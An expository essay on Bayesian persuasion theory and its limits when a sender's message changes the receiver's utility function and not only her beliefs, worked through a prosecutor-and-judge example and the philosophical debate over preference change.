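# Messages that change preferences rather than beliefs: a limit of Bayesian persuasion models

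## What does Bayesian persuasion assume about the person being persuaded?

Bayesian persuasion is a theory in economics about how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what information the other will get. It is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the theory its standard form. Economists also call the field information design, and *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists applications such as school grades, bank stress tests and the placing of speed traps.

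In Bayesian persuasion, a message works by changing what the listener believes, but some messages seem to change what the listener wants. A campaign may leave a voter caring more about crime and less about taxes without telling her anything new about either. A patient may choose differently when a doctor describes a 90 percent chance of survival rather than a 10 percent chance of death. Whether the theory can account for such messages depends on what it assumes about the listener.

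The model has a sender, who chooses what evidence to produce, and a receiver, who sees the evidence and then acts. The receiver's best action depends on the state, a fact about the world that she does not know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. She starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state. The sender picks a signal, which in this literature means a whole procedure that fixes how likely each message is in each state. A forensic test with known error rates is an example. When the message arrives, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to a posterior, her revised probabilities. Her utility function assigns a value to each action in each state, and she takes the action with the highest average value, weighting each state by its posterior probability.

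The sender publicly chooses the signal before any message exists, and cannot hide or alter the message afterwards. Economists call this commitment, and without it the receiver would have to wonder why she was hearing this message and not another. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where law or custom commits the sender. For instance, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that a sender without commitment never gains more than one who has it, so the model gives an upper bound on what a sender can achieve through information alone. Kamenica calls the receiver's behaviour under commitment "mechanical" because she has no strategy to work out.

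### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). The judge gets utility 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by convention she chooses the verdict the sender prefers.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge would therefore acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict 30 percent of the time if an investigation always uncovered the truth.

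The prosecutor can double that figure. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. He designs an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 3/7. It reports "innocent" for the other 40. When the judge reads "innocent", her posterior probability of guilt is 0 and she acquits. When she reads "guilty", her posterior is 0.5, because half of the 60 defendants with that report are guilty, and she convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

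The judge has not been fooled. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 guilty people convicted, 40 innocent people acquitted), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. He cannot gain more, because adding one more innocent person to the "guilty" group would lower her posterior probability of guilt for that group below 0.5, and she would then convict no one.

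The judge's posteriors, averaged over all the messages the sender might send, must equal her prior. If one message makes her more suspicious, another must make her less so. In this example, she reaches a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility. They prove that a rational receiver imposes no other restriction, since some signal can produce any set of posteriors with the right average. The sender can therefore choose the posteriors directly, without considering witnesses and tests, and then calculate the signal. For example, the share of innocent defendants who get a "guilty" report is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

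This turns the search for the best signal into a problem in geometry. Write μ for the receiver's probability of guilt and v̂(μ) for the sender's expected payoff when she holds it. With two states and a prior of μ₀, the sender's best payoff is

V(μ₀) = max [ p·v̂(μ₁) + (1 − p)·v̂(μ₂) ], subject to p·μ₁ + (1 − p)·μ₂ = μ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two posteriors and p is the probability of reaching μ₁. On a graph, v̂ is flat at 0 until μ reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. Join any two points of the graph with a straight line, and the height of the line above the prior is the payoff from splitting the judge's belief between those two points. The best line runs from a payoff of 0 at μ = 0 to a payoff of 1 at μ = 0.5, and above the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6. Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the lowest concave curve that never dips below v̂. Economists call that curve the concavification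 of v̂, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when it lies above v̂ at the prior. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the technique in the 1960s, as Kamenica recounts, while studying for the US government whether American negotiating strategy in arms talks might give away the nature of the American arsenal.

The construction uses a single graph of v̂. The judge's utility function puts the graph's jump at 0.5, and the jump must stay there whichever message she reads. A message that made her dread convicting an innocent person would move the jump.

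### Assumptions about the receiver

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and applies Bayes' rule without error. Because she updates correctly, information cannot, on average, leave her worse off as measured by her own utility function. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that she can always ignore the message and take the action she would have taken anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, limited rationality may be to blame. But limited rationality does not always cause harm. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* also proves that, under the form of bias it models, a receiver who acts on biased posteriors still does at least as well as she would with no message, however large the bias.

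She also has a utility function that the sender knows and that no message alters. Economists have readily dropped the assumption that the sender knows it. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) consider a judge with a private aversion to convicting the innocent, which shifts the probability of guilt at which she will convict. The prosecutor averages over the judges he might be facing, recalculates v̂, and proceeds as before.

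In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) studied a sender who knows each of the receiver's utilities only to within a small interval and has no probabilities for the values inside it. They found that the standard prediction survives in all but knife-edge cases, but it can fail badly in those. In one, the sender is a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. The recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when he is certain she is qualified. If he breaks the tie in her favor, she earns 0.5 on average by revealing everything. If the long-term contract is worth even slightly less to him than the short-term one, he never offers it, and her payoff drops below 0.1.

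In all this work, the sender may not know the receiver's utility, but the message doesn't change it. The 2011 article rules out such a change by barring the sender from making transfers "or affecting Receiver's payoffs in any way". That clause was probably written with bribes in mind, but it also excludes a speech that changes what the judge cares about.

Finally, the classical models assume that the receiver does not care how the sender words a message. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the correlation between states and messages matters in these models. The prosecutor could swap the labels "guilty" and "innocent", or replace them with colours, and the judge would convict the same people, provided she knew the code. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the sender choose a framing, such as an advertising slogan,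 which sets the receiver's prior before any evidence arrives. Wording then matters a good deal, but only because it changes the receiver's beliefs, and her utility function stays the same.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

A person's preferences between actions can change often even if her utility function is fixed. Suppose that getting wet lowers a commuter's utility by 10 units and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2. When the chance of rain is 10 percent, leaving the umbrella at home lowers her expected utility by 1, so she leaves it. If a forecast then raises the chance to 60 percent, leaving it would lower her expected utility by 6, so she takes it. The forecast reverses her preference between taking the umbrella and leaving it without changing the utility she assigns to getting wet or carrying the umbrella.

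Her preference about the umbrella is a derived preference. It follows from her beliefs and her utilities, so news about the weather can change it. Her preference for being dry over being wet, when both outcomes are fully described, is a fundamental preference, which no further fact about the world would change. Similarly, the judge already wants to give just verdicts and comes to want to convict this defendant when she reads the report.

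Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, distinguish doxastic preference change, which comes from a change of belief, from valuational change, which comes from a change in a person's basic evaluations. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may drop the preference when she stops believing it, which is a doxastic change. Growing tired of a favourite mustard can be a valuational change, since it need not involve learning anything about mustard. The entry also describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of doxastic change, in which a person's utilities over possible worlds (complete ways that things might be) stay fixed and only the probabilities change. Bayesian persuasion treats the receiver in the same way. Whether fundamental preferences change at all is disputed. George Stigler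 and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes can explain even addiction and fashion.

If preferences do change, a sender might change them. A preference-changing message alters the receiver's utility function, or the weights she uses in choosing, directly rather than through her beliefs about the state. It can do this in at least three ways, which the commuter example can illustrate.

- **A change of taste.** A friend's enthusiasm gives her a liking for walks in the rain, and getting wet now costs her 1 where it used to cost 10. Even at a 60 percent chance of rain she leaves the umbrella at home, and if she gets soaked she hardly minds.
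- **A frame.** This is a feature of how someone presents a choice that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The forecaster announces a 40 percent chance of a dry day in place of a 60 percent chance of rain. The two statements are equivalent, yet she takes the umbrella after one and leaves it after the other.
- **A shift of decision weight.** Decision weight is how much something counts at the moment of choice, which may differ from how much the person values it. A poster of a drenched pedestrian hangs by her door. She would still put the cost of getting wet at 10 if anyone asked her, but as she leaves she acts as though it were 30, and takes the umbrella on a day with a 10 percent chance of rain.

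The routes can overlap. The word "rain" may work as a frame because it draws attention to getting wet, which gives that outcome more weight. The poster might also be evidence if her landlord puts it up only on bad days, and then part of its effect would be an ordinary change of belief. An observer could not tell from a single choice about an umbrella which of these had happened.

Messages that change preferences fit awkwardly into Kamenica and Gentzkow's own classification. They end their article by naming two ways to get a person to do something. One is to provide incentives, which they define as anything that changes marginal utility (the extra utility from doing a little more of something), such as payments, coercion and the supply of complementary goods. The other is to persuade, which they define as anything that changes beliefs. The friend who gives the commuter a taste for rain has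 changed her marginal utility, so by these definitions he has provided an incentive. But he only talked to her, without paying or threatening her, and most people would call that persuasion.

Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, models a receiver whose preferences can change. She starts with an attitude to risk, represented by a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and revises that attitude once she observes the state. Her evaluations of risk before and after the observation must be consistent with each other. The sender can still only choose evidence about the state. Because the receiver's caution rises or falls as a consequence of what she learns, Liu's signals work through beliefs and are not preference-changing messages in the sense defined here.

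## Which results fail when a message changes utility?

Suppose the prosecutor opens the trial with a speech about the victims of unpunished crime. He gives the same speech whoever is on trial, so the judge learns nothing from it about this defendant, but it changes her utility function. Before the speech, she valued convicting a guilty person and acquitting an innocent one at 1 each, and a wrong verdict at 0. Afterward, she values convicting a guilty person at w, and the other values stay the same.

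When the judge's probability of guilt is μ, convicting is worth wμ to her and acquitting is worth 1 − μ, so she convicts when μ is at least 1/(1 + w). With w = 1, this is the original threshold of 0.5. If the speech raises w to 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.4, and the prosecutor can redesign his investigation to exploit it. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Under the original threshold, he could report "guilty" for those 30 and for 30 innocent defendants. Now he can report it for 45 innocent defendants, because 30 out of 75 is exactly 0.4. The judge convicts 75 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent.

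In general, she convicts a share 0.3(1 + w) of defendants until w reaches 7/3. At that point the threshold equals her prior of 0.3, and she convicts everyone without any evidence.

| w | Conviction threshold | Share convicted | Judge's average utility, original function | Judge's average utility, new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
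| 7/3 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Her original utility function counts correct verdicts. When w is 1.5, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 25 innocent ones per 100 defendants, so her average under the original function falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Under the new function, her average is 1.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.70, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

The 0.70 in the last column is meaningful only when compared with other values of the same utility function. If the speech had left the value of convicting the guilty at 1 and cut the value of acquitting the innocent to 2/3, she would give the same verdicts, but the figure would be 0.47. Under the new function, the trial leaves her exactly as well off as acquitting everyone would, but under the original function it leaves her worse off. Which function is the right welfare benchmark is a separate question.

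### Information can do harm

The standard result that information never leaves the receiver worse off on average, which economists credit to David Blackwell, has a short proof. Write a₀ for the action she would take on her prior μ₀, a(s) for the action she takes after message s, p(s) for the probability of that message, μₛ for the posterior it produces, and U(a, μ) for the expected utility of action a at belief μ. Then

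Σ p(s)·U(a(s), μₛ) ≥ Σ p(s)·U(a₀, μₛ) = U(a₀, μ₀).

The left side is what she gets by responding to the messages, and the right side is what she gets by ignoring them. The inequality holds because she chooses a(s) to maximise U. The equality holds because expected utility is linear in beliefs and the posteriors average to the prior, so the average of expected utility over the posteriors equals its value at the prior.

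The inequality may not hold after the speech, because the judge then chooses a(s) to maximise her new utility, and that action may do poorly by her old one. She also cannot protect herself by ignoring the speech as she could ignore a report, because the speech did not change her utility by giving her a reason she could set aside.

When w is 1.5, she is harmed only if the prosecutor both gives the speech and uses the new investigation, which is fitted to her changed utility function. If she hears the speech but sees no evidence, her prior of 0.3 is still below the new threshold of 0.4, so she acquits everyone and scores 0.70 by her original function. If she sees the new investigation without the speech, a "guilty" report raises her belief only to 0.4, which is below her original threshold of 0.5, so she again acquits everyone. Adding the speech to the old investigation changes no verdicts.

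Information can also hurt a receiver whose utility function never changes. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) studies people whose beliefs directly affect their well-being. In one example, a speaker learns just before a seminar that the slides contain embarrassing typos, but has no laptop to fix them. Here the inequality holds and the equality fails, because utility is no longer linear in beliefs. The speaker is worse off by the only utility function they have, whereas the judge is worse off only by the one she had before the message.

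### Messages that lead to the same action cannot always be merged

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two reports both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can replace them with a single recommendation to convict. The judge's posterior after the merged message is a weighted average of the two old posteriors, and because expected utility is linear in beliefs, an action that was best at both is best at any average of them. The sender can therefore ignore wording and consider only recommendations, which simplifies the theory a great deal.

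Suppose the prosecutor gives his speech in only some trials. A third of defendants get a bare report of "guilty", which gives the judge a posterior of 0.5. Another third get a report of "guilty" together with the speech, which gives her a posterior of 0.4. The rest get a report of "innocent". She convicts in the first two cases. If he merges those two cases into one bare report, her posterior is 0.45, which is below her threshold of 0.5 without the speech, so she acquits. If he merges them and gives the speech every time, she convicts. The recommendation "convict" and her posterior are therefore not enough to predict the verdict, because it also depends on whether she heard the speech.

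Merging also fails for a receiver with fixed but unusual preferences. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) gives an abstract example that a story about repairs can illustrate. A manager will pay for a repair only if she is at least two-thirds sure which part has broken. It is equally likely that part A, part B, part C or nothing has broken. The mechanic names the broken part, and if nothing has broken he names one of the three at random. Whichever part he names, she is 75 percent sure it has broken, so she pays. If he merges the three reports into "you need a repair", she gives each of the four possibilities a 25 percent chance and refuses. He needs three messages to make sure she pays, although she has only two actions to choose from. With two messages, she would pay at most 3/8 of the time.

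Some of the simplification still holds. The judge has one utility function within each frame, so the prosecutor can merge messages that share both an action and a frame. With two verdicts and five possible speeches, he needs at most ten messages.

Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, found a repair of the same form for a receiver who judges each action by the average of its worst outcomes. Merging two messages can change which outcomes count as the worst, and so change her choice. But her value for each action is the largest of a finite list of linear functions of her beliefs. If the sender merges only messages that lead to the same action and for which the same function is largest, her choices stay the same, and the sender can find the best signal by linear programming, a standard and fast method. Chen's receiver has a fixed attitude to risk, so the result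 is a mathematical parallel and is not evidence about speeches.

### The prior no longer caps the sender's success

With w = 1, the prior limits convictions to 60 percent, whatever investigation the prosecutor chooses. In particular, he can never get everyone convicted. If the judge convicted after every message, convicting would be best for her at every posterior. Because expected utility is linear in beliefs, convicting would then also be best at the prior, where she in fact acquits. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove this result for expected-utility receivers in general. It does not hold in their own example, where the manager always pays although she would refuse on her prior.

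Bayes plausibility still holds after the speech. The speech carries no evidence, so the judge's posteriors average 0.3 whatever the value of w. But no similar constraint applies to her utility function. A speech that makes her more willing to convict in one trial need not make her less willing in another, so the prosecutor can raise w in every trial.

For any prior μ₀ above zero, setting w to (1 − μ₀)/μ₀ makes conviction certain. When one defendant in a hundred is guilty, that value is 99. No speech is likely to have so large an effect on people, but nothing in the theory rules it out. In the standard model, one can calculate the limit of persuasion from the prior and the utility functions. If messages can change utility, one also has to know how much they can change it.

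The prosecutor also no longer depends on commitment in the same way. When w reaches 7/3, he needs no investigation and so has nothing to commit to.

### Concavification survives within a frame

Much of the theory still works if the prosecutor must choose his speech before anyone knows anything about the defendant. Each available speech gives the judge a definite utility function, and so a definite graph of his payoff against her posterior, with a jump at 1/(1 + w). He finds the concavification for every speech and picks the speech whose curve is highest at the prior. Written as a formula, his best payoff is

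max over frames f of V_f(μ₀),

where V_f is the concavification of his payoff graph under frame f. Dütting and colleagues use the same two-step structure, although their frames move the receiver's prior and leave her utility alone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that in examples like this one, the judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence and is exactly indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. Both properties still hold when w is 1.5, but the judge is then indifferent under her new utility. Under her original utility, she would strongly prefer to acquit someone whose probability of guilt was 0.4.

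If the prosecutor can choose the speech case by case, the speech becomes evidence. A judge who knows that the prosecutor gives it only when the report is "guilty" will update on hearing it. Dütting and colleagues exclude such frames because a frame correlated with the state acts as a signal. If the frame also changes the judge's utility, the prosecutor can still calculate his best policy, provided the judge updates correctly on the frame. At each posterior, he takes the highest payoff that any frame would give him, then concavifies the resulting curve.

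The method carries over to the judge example for another reason. Multiplying the value of convicting the guilty by 1.5 has the same effect on the judge's choice as multiplying the prior odds of guilt by 1.5. The judge with w = 1.5 therefore convicts after exactly the same reports as a judge whose utility never changed but who started with a mistaken prior of 0.39 instead of 0.3, and an observer who saw only the verdicts could not tell the two apart. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) treats a receiver with a different prior as someone who distorts the correct posterior in a predictable way. It proves that concavification works for all such receivers once the sender redraws his payoff graph to allow for the distortion.

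Their method requires the distortion to depend only on the correct posterior. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explains why the method fails when the sender can send several signals in sequence. Different sequences may bring a Bayesian to the same posterior but leave a biased receiver with different beliefs. A similar problem would arise if speeches had a cumulative effect on the judge, because the prosecutor would have to track what she had heard as well as what she believed.

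### Misjudging the receiver's utility

So far the prosecutor has known exactly how his speech affects the judge. *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion* (Robertson 2018) shows how much depends on that knowledge. Its judge is loss-averse, so a loss matters more to her than an equal gain. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict, 0 for acquitting a guilty person and −λ for convicting an innocent one. She convicts when the probability of guilt is at least (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). Robertson sets λ at 2.75, the mean of several experimental estimates, which makes the threshold 15/19, or about 0.79. The prosecutor's best investigation then gets 38 percent of defendants convicted, compared with 60 percent in the original example, and reports "guilty" for only 11 percent of innocent defendants. This judge reaches the same verdicts as a judge with w = 4/15.

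If the prosecutor knows λ, he gets a higher conviction rate than the 30 percent he would get by revealing everything, however loss-averse the judge is. If he is wrong about λ, the result depends heavily on whether his estimate is too high or too low. If he thinks λ is 3, he aims for a posterior of 0.80, slightly more than the judge needs, and she convicts 37.5 percent of defendants instead of 38. If he thinks λ is 2.5, he aims for 0.78, just below her threshold, and she acquits everyone. Robertson proves that she acquits everyone whenever he underestimates λ, however slightly.

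No message makes Robertson's judge loss-averse, but the same asymmetry applies to a prosecutor who relies on a speech. If he thinks the speech has raised w to 1.5 but it has only raised it to 1.4, her threshold is about 0.417. His investigation raises her belief in guilt only to 0.4, so he gets no convictions, when he could have had 60 percent without the speech. Robertson also suggests that teaching judges privately about the dangers of wrongful conviction might strengthen their loss aversion and so prevent some wrongful convictions. If it worked and the prosecutor did not find out, he would lose far more convictions than the change in the judge's threshold alone would suggest.

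A prosecutor can protect himself against small errors with little loss. If he aims for 0.42 instead of 0.40, he convicts 71 percent instead of 75, and his plan works for any w above about 1.38. Gradwohl and colleagues use such small adjustments to prove that slight ignorance of the receiver's utility seldom hurts the sender much.

A sender can do much worse when his error about the receiver's utility is large. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) considers a sender who wants the receiver to say yes but does not know her utility. His regret is how much higher his success rate would be if he knew it. If he knows nothing about her utility and there are many possible states, no signal guarantees him a regret much below the maximum of 1. If he knows only how she ranks the states, from those where yes is worst for her to those where it is best,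 he can keep his regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, by randomising over how many unfavourable cases to group with the favourable ones.

The prosecutor has that knowledge, because any positive w leaves the judge more willing to convict a guilty defendant than an innocent one. He therefore has some protection even if he doesn't know how strong his speech was, although a possible shortfall of 37 percentage points is large compared with a success rate of 60 percent. If a speech convinced her that the law itself was unjust, she might want to acquit the guilty too, and he could no longer rely on her ranking of the states.

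## Is apparent preference change really belief change?

An economist who wants to keep the standard theory can argue that the prosecutor's speech changed the judge's beliefs, perhaps about crime or about herself, and not her utility function. Her verdicts would then have changed because her beliefs did. If every apparent change of preference works like this, Bayesian persuasion doesn't need a new theory of the receiver. Its models only have to include more things that she is uncertain about.

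The best-known defence of fixed preferences is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They take the title, "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, because both stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. The title is usually taken to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove directly that tastes are stable and shared, and ask readers to judge the claim by how much behaviour it explains.

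### Households that produce their own enjoyment

Stigler and Becker assume that people want market goods only for what they can produce with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. A household combines goods, time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as prestige or the appreciation of music. Its utility depends only on these commodities. They are not sold in markets, but each has a shadow price, which is the money and time the household needs to produce one more unit.

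They apply this to the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In their version, the person has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. He produces M from listening time and skill, and his skill grows with past listening. Suppose an hour of Bach gives him one unit of appreciation as a beginner and two units after a year of practice. The shadow price of a unit has fallen from an hour to half an hour, so he consumes more of it, as he would of anything that became cheaper.

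His listening time may rise or fall. If halving the price triples the amount of appreciation he wants, his listening time rises by half. If it raises the amount by only 50 percent, his listening time falls by a quarter, though he still gets more appreciation than before. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that listening time is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price.

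Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's later capacity to produce it, so its shadow price rises. He ends up with less euphoria, but if his demand is inelastic he takes more heroin to get it. (Becker and Kevin Murphy later built a theory of rational addiction on this idea.)

The beginner has gained a skill and the heroin user has lost a capacity, and neither change is a change of belief. The beginner may have known from the start exactly how much he would enjoy Bach after a year. Stigler and Becker argue that prices and incomes, including shadow prices, can explain behaviour without any change in tastes. The claim that every change of preference is a change of belief is much narrower, and a successful account of music or heroin use does not support it.

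Explaining an apparent preference change as a gain in skill also does not reconcile it with Bayesian persuasion. In that theory, the receiver's utility function ranks actions in each state, and going to a concert is an action. A lesson that doubles her pleasure from the concert changes that function, even if her utility from music appreciation itself stays the same.

Stigler and Becker's account of advertising does involve belief. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that it changes how much of a commodity, such as prestige, people think a product yields. Suppose a buyer thinks a $40 necklace would give her two units of prestige, so she would pay $20 a unit. If an advertisement convinces her that it would give four, the price per unit falls to $10 and she is more likely to buy the necklace, although she wants prestige no more than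 before.

But Stigler and Becker say that the knowledge advertising supplies may be "real or fancied", and that the household may believe the advertisement "correctly or incorrectly". A Bayesian buyer can also make mistakes, but no advertiser can raise her estimate on average, because her posteriors must average to her prior. If a firm runs the same flattering advertisement whatever the quality of its necklaces, she learns nothing about quality from it. An account in which fancied knowledge raises demand year after year therefore keeps tastes fixed but abandons Bayes' rule.

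### Three models of revision

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines how far fixed tastes can serve as a general explanation of behaviour. He compares three models, which differ in what they hold fixed.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and fundamental desires |
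| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
| Generalized conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of the three |

Classical conditioning is ordinary updating by Bayes' rule, as when the commuter reads the forecast and revises her probability of rain.

Jeffrey conditioning covers changes in belief that do not come from learning a definite fact. A glimpse of the sky in poor light might raise her probability of rain from 10 to 60 percent, though she could not state what she had learned. Her other beliefs then adjust. If she thinks the train is late half the time in rain and a tenth of the time in dry weather, her probability of a late train rises from 0.14 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The two conditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, do not change.

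Generalized conditioning treats desires in the same way. The commuter's dislike of getting wet might fall from 10 to 1, and her preferences about umbrellas and bus fares would adjust to match. Her conditional attitudes again stay the same. Supposing that she gets wet, she still prefers a warm bus home to a cold walk by the same margin as before.

The receiver in Bayesian persuasion updates by classical conditioning. A judge whose prior shifts without evidence fits the Jeffrey model, and a judge whose w changes needs the generalized model. The fixed-taste thesis can therefore use the first two models but not the third. Bradley doubts that using only those two gives better explanations. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) report in *Preference Change* that he concludes the hidden changes of belief needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better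 constrained by evidence.

Generalized conditioning shows how the rest of a person's attitudes should adjust once one of them has changed, but not what causes the first change or how large it will be. A prosecutor therefore can't use it to predict how far his speech will move w, which is what he most needs to know. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and as neglecting an important mechanism of change.

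### One set of verdicts, two explanations

The judge's verdicts cannot settle whether the speech changed her beliefs or her utility. Write L for the number of times more likely a report is when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent. With a prior μ₀, she convicts when

[μ₀ / (1 − μ₀)] × L × w ≥ 1.

The first term is the prior odds of guilt. For any given report, her verdict depends only on the product of those odds and w. If her prior is 0.3 and the speech raises w to 1.5, the product is 3/7 × 1.5 = 9/14. If the speech instead leaves w at 1 and raises her perceived prior to 9/23, the product is 9/14 × 1 = 9/14. Either way, she convicts when L is at least 14/9.

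The prosecutor's best investigation is then the same in both cases. It is the one with 45 false reports of "guilty" among 70 innocent defendants, which makes L exactly 70/45 = 14/9, and she convicts with probability 0.75. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Value of convicting the guilty (w) | Judge's perceived prior | Prior odds × w | Share actually convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 9/14 | 75% |
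| 1 | 9/23, or about 0.39 | 9/14 | 75% |
| 3 | 3/17, or about 0.18 | 9/14 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9/16, or about 0.56 | 9/14 | 75% |

In every row, 30 percent of defendants are in fact guilty. The third row describes a speech that makes the judge think guilt less likely but leaves her three times as keen to convict the guilty. An observer could not tell the rows apart by watching more trials, because each report affects the judge's verdict only through L.

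Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assumption. Economists commonly infer probabilities from choices using Leonard Savage's framework, in which the value of a consequence cannot depend on the state. If the consequence is "a correct verdict", convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent must be worth the same, so w is 1. An observer who makes this assumption will always conclude that the speech changed the judge's beliefs, but that conclusion comes from the assumption, not her behaviour. To tell whether her beliefs or her preferences changed, the observer needs evidence other than verdicts, such as her own estimate of the probability of guilt.

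The belief explanation keeps the judge's utility function fixed, but it is inconsistent with the theory's assumption that she is Bayesian. The speech carries no evidence about guilt, so a judge who followed Bayes' rule would keep her prior at 0.3. If she moves to 9/23, she has made a mistake.

### Learning what one likes

A more ambitious version of the belief explanation avoids that problem. In this version, the speech taught the judge something about herself and nothing about the defendant. The state now includes both whether the defendant is guilty and how much she would care about convicting him if she fully understood her own preferences. Her utility function covers every combination of the two and never changes, so her apparent change in preference was an ordinary Bayesian update about how much she would care.

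Some apparent changes in preference are naturally described as changes in belief. A person who has never eaten an oyster does not know whether she likes them, and she finds out at the first bite.

The belief-change account can be made to fit the judge as well. Suppose that before the speech she is unsure whether convicting a guilty person is worth 0.5 or 1.5 to her, and thinks the two equally likely. She acts on the average, 1, so her threshold is 0.5. While listening to the prosecutor, she updates by Bayes' rule and realises that the value is 1.5. Her threshold falls to 0.4, so the prosecutor can now get 75 percent of defendants convicted.

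But Bayes plausibility now applies to w as well as to guilt. If she can learn from the speech that convicting the guilty is worth 1.5, she must also have a chance of learning that it is worth only 0.5. Her threshold would then rise to 2/3, and the best investigation would get 45 percent of defendants convicted. The two discoveries are equally likely, so the prosecutor expects a 60 percent conviction rate, the same as without the speech.

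This does not depend on the particular numbers. The share convicted rises linearly with w until everyone is convicted, so up to that point the prosecutor's average success depends only on the average of w, which honest learning cannot change. Beyond that point, a higher w gains him nothing, so what the judge learns about her values can lower his average but not raise it. As long as her uncertainty about those values is independent of whether this defendant is guilty, he cannot gain on average by teaching her about them. If the speech actually changes w from 1 to 1.5, however, he gains 15 percentage points at every trial. A sender with a different payoff might profit from a receiver's learning about her own values, but that learning still could not change the average of w.

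Redescribing preference change as learning about one's own tastes therefore makes a prediction if people are also assumed to follow Bayes' rule. Messages that teach people what they like should push some of them one way and some the other. Messages that push nearly everyone the same way count against the redescription, unless the whole audience had misjudged its own tastes in the same direction. A defender can always assume such a shared error, but if he does so whenever the shifts don't average out, the redescription no longer predicts anything and only relabels changes of taste.

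### Was there a fact to learn?

The oyster case works because there was probably already a fact for the diner to discover, namely that she would enjoy oysters. It is less clear that the judge had a settled value for w before anyone spoke to her.

Suppose a speech about the victims of crime would bring her w to 1.5, while a speech about people wrongly imprisoned would bring it to 0.5. Both statements are true of her today, but neither is enough to determine what she really values. The defender can add an entry to the state for each possible speech, recording what she would value after hearing it. When she hears the speech about victims, she learns the entry for that speech. But that entry describes a change in how much she values convictions, so the enlarged state still contains the preference change it was meant to remove.

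A reliable friend might tell the judge, "If you heard that speech, you would care about convictions 50% more." The judge would then have the information the speech was supposed to give her, yet she might feel no more inclined to convict. If she changes only when she hears the speech itself, the speech has done more than inform her.

An informative message can also change preferences that its information gives no reason to change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who gets a letter about the death of someone she loves and loses her taste for social events. She learns nothing about parties from the letter that would justify avoiding them. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that new information justifies from those it merely causes, and the belief explanation fits only the first kind.

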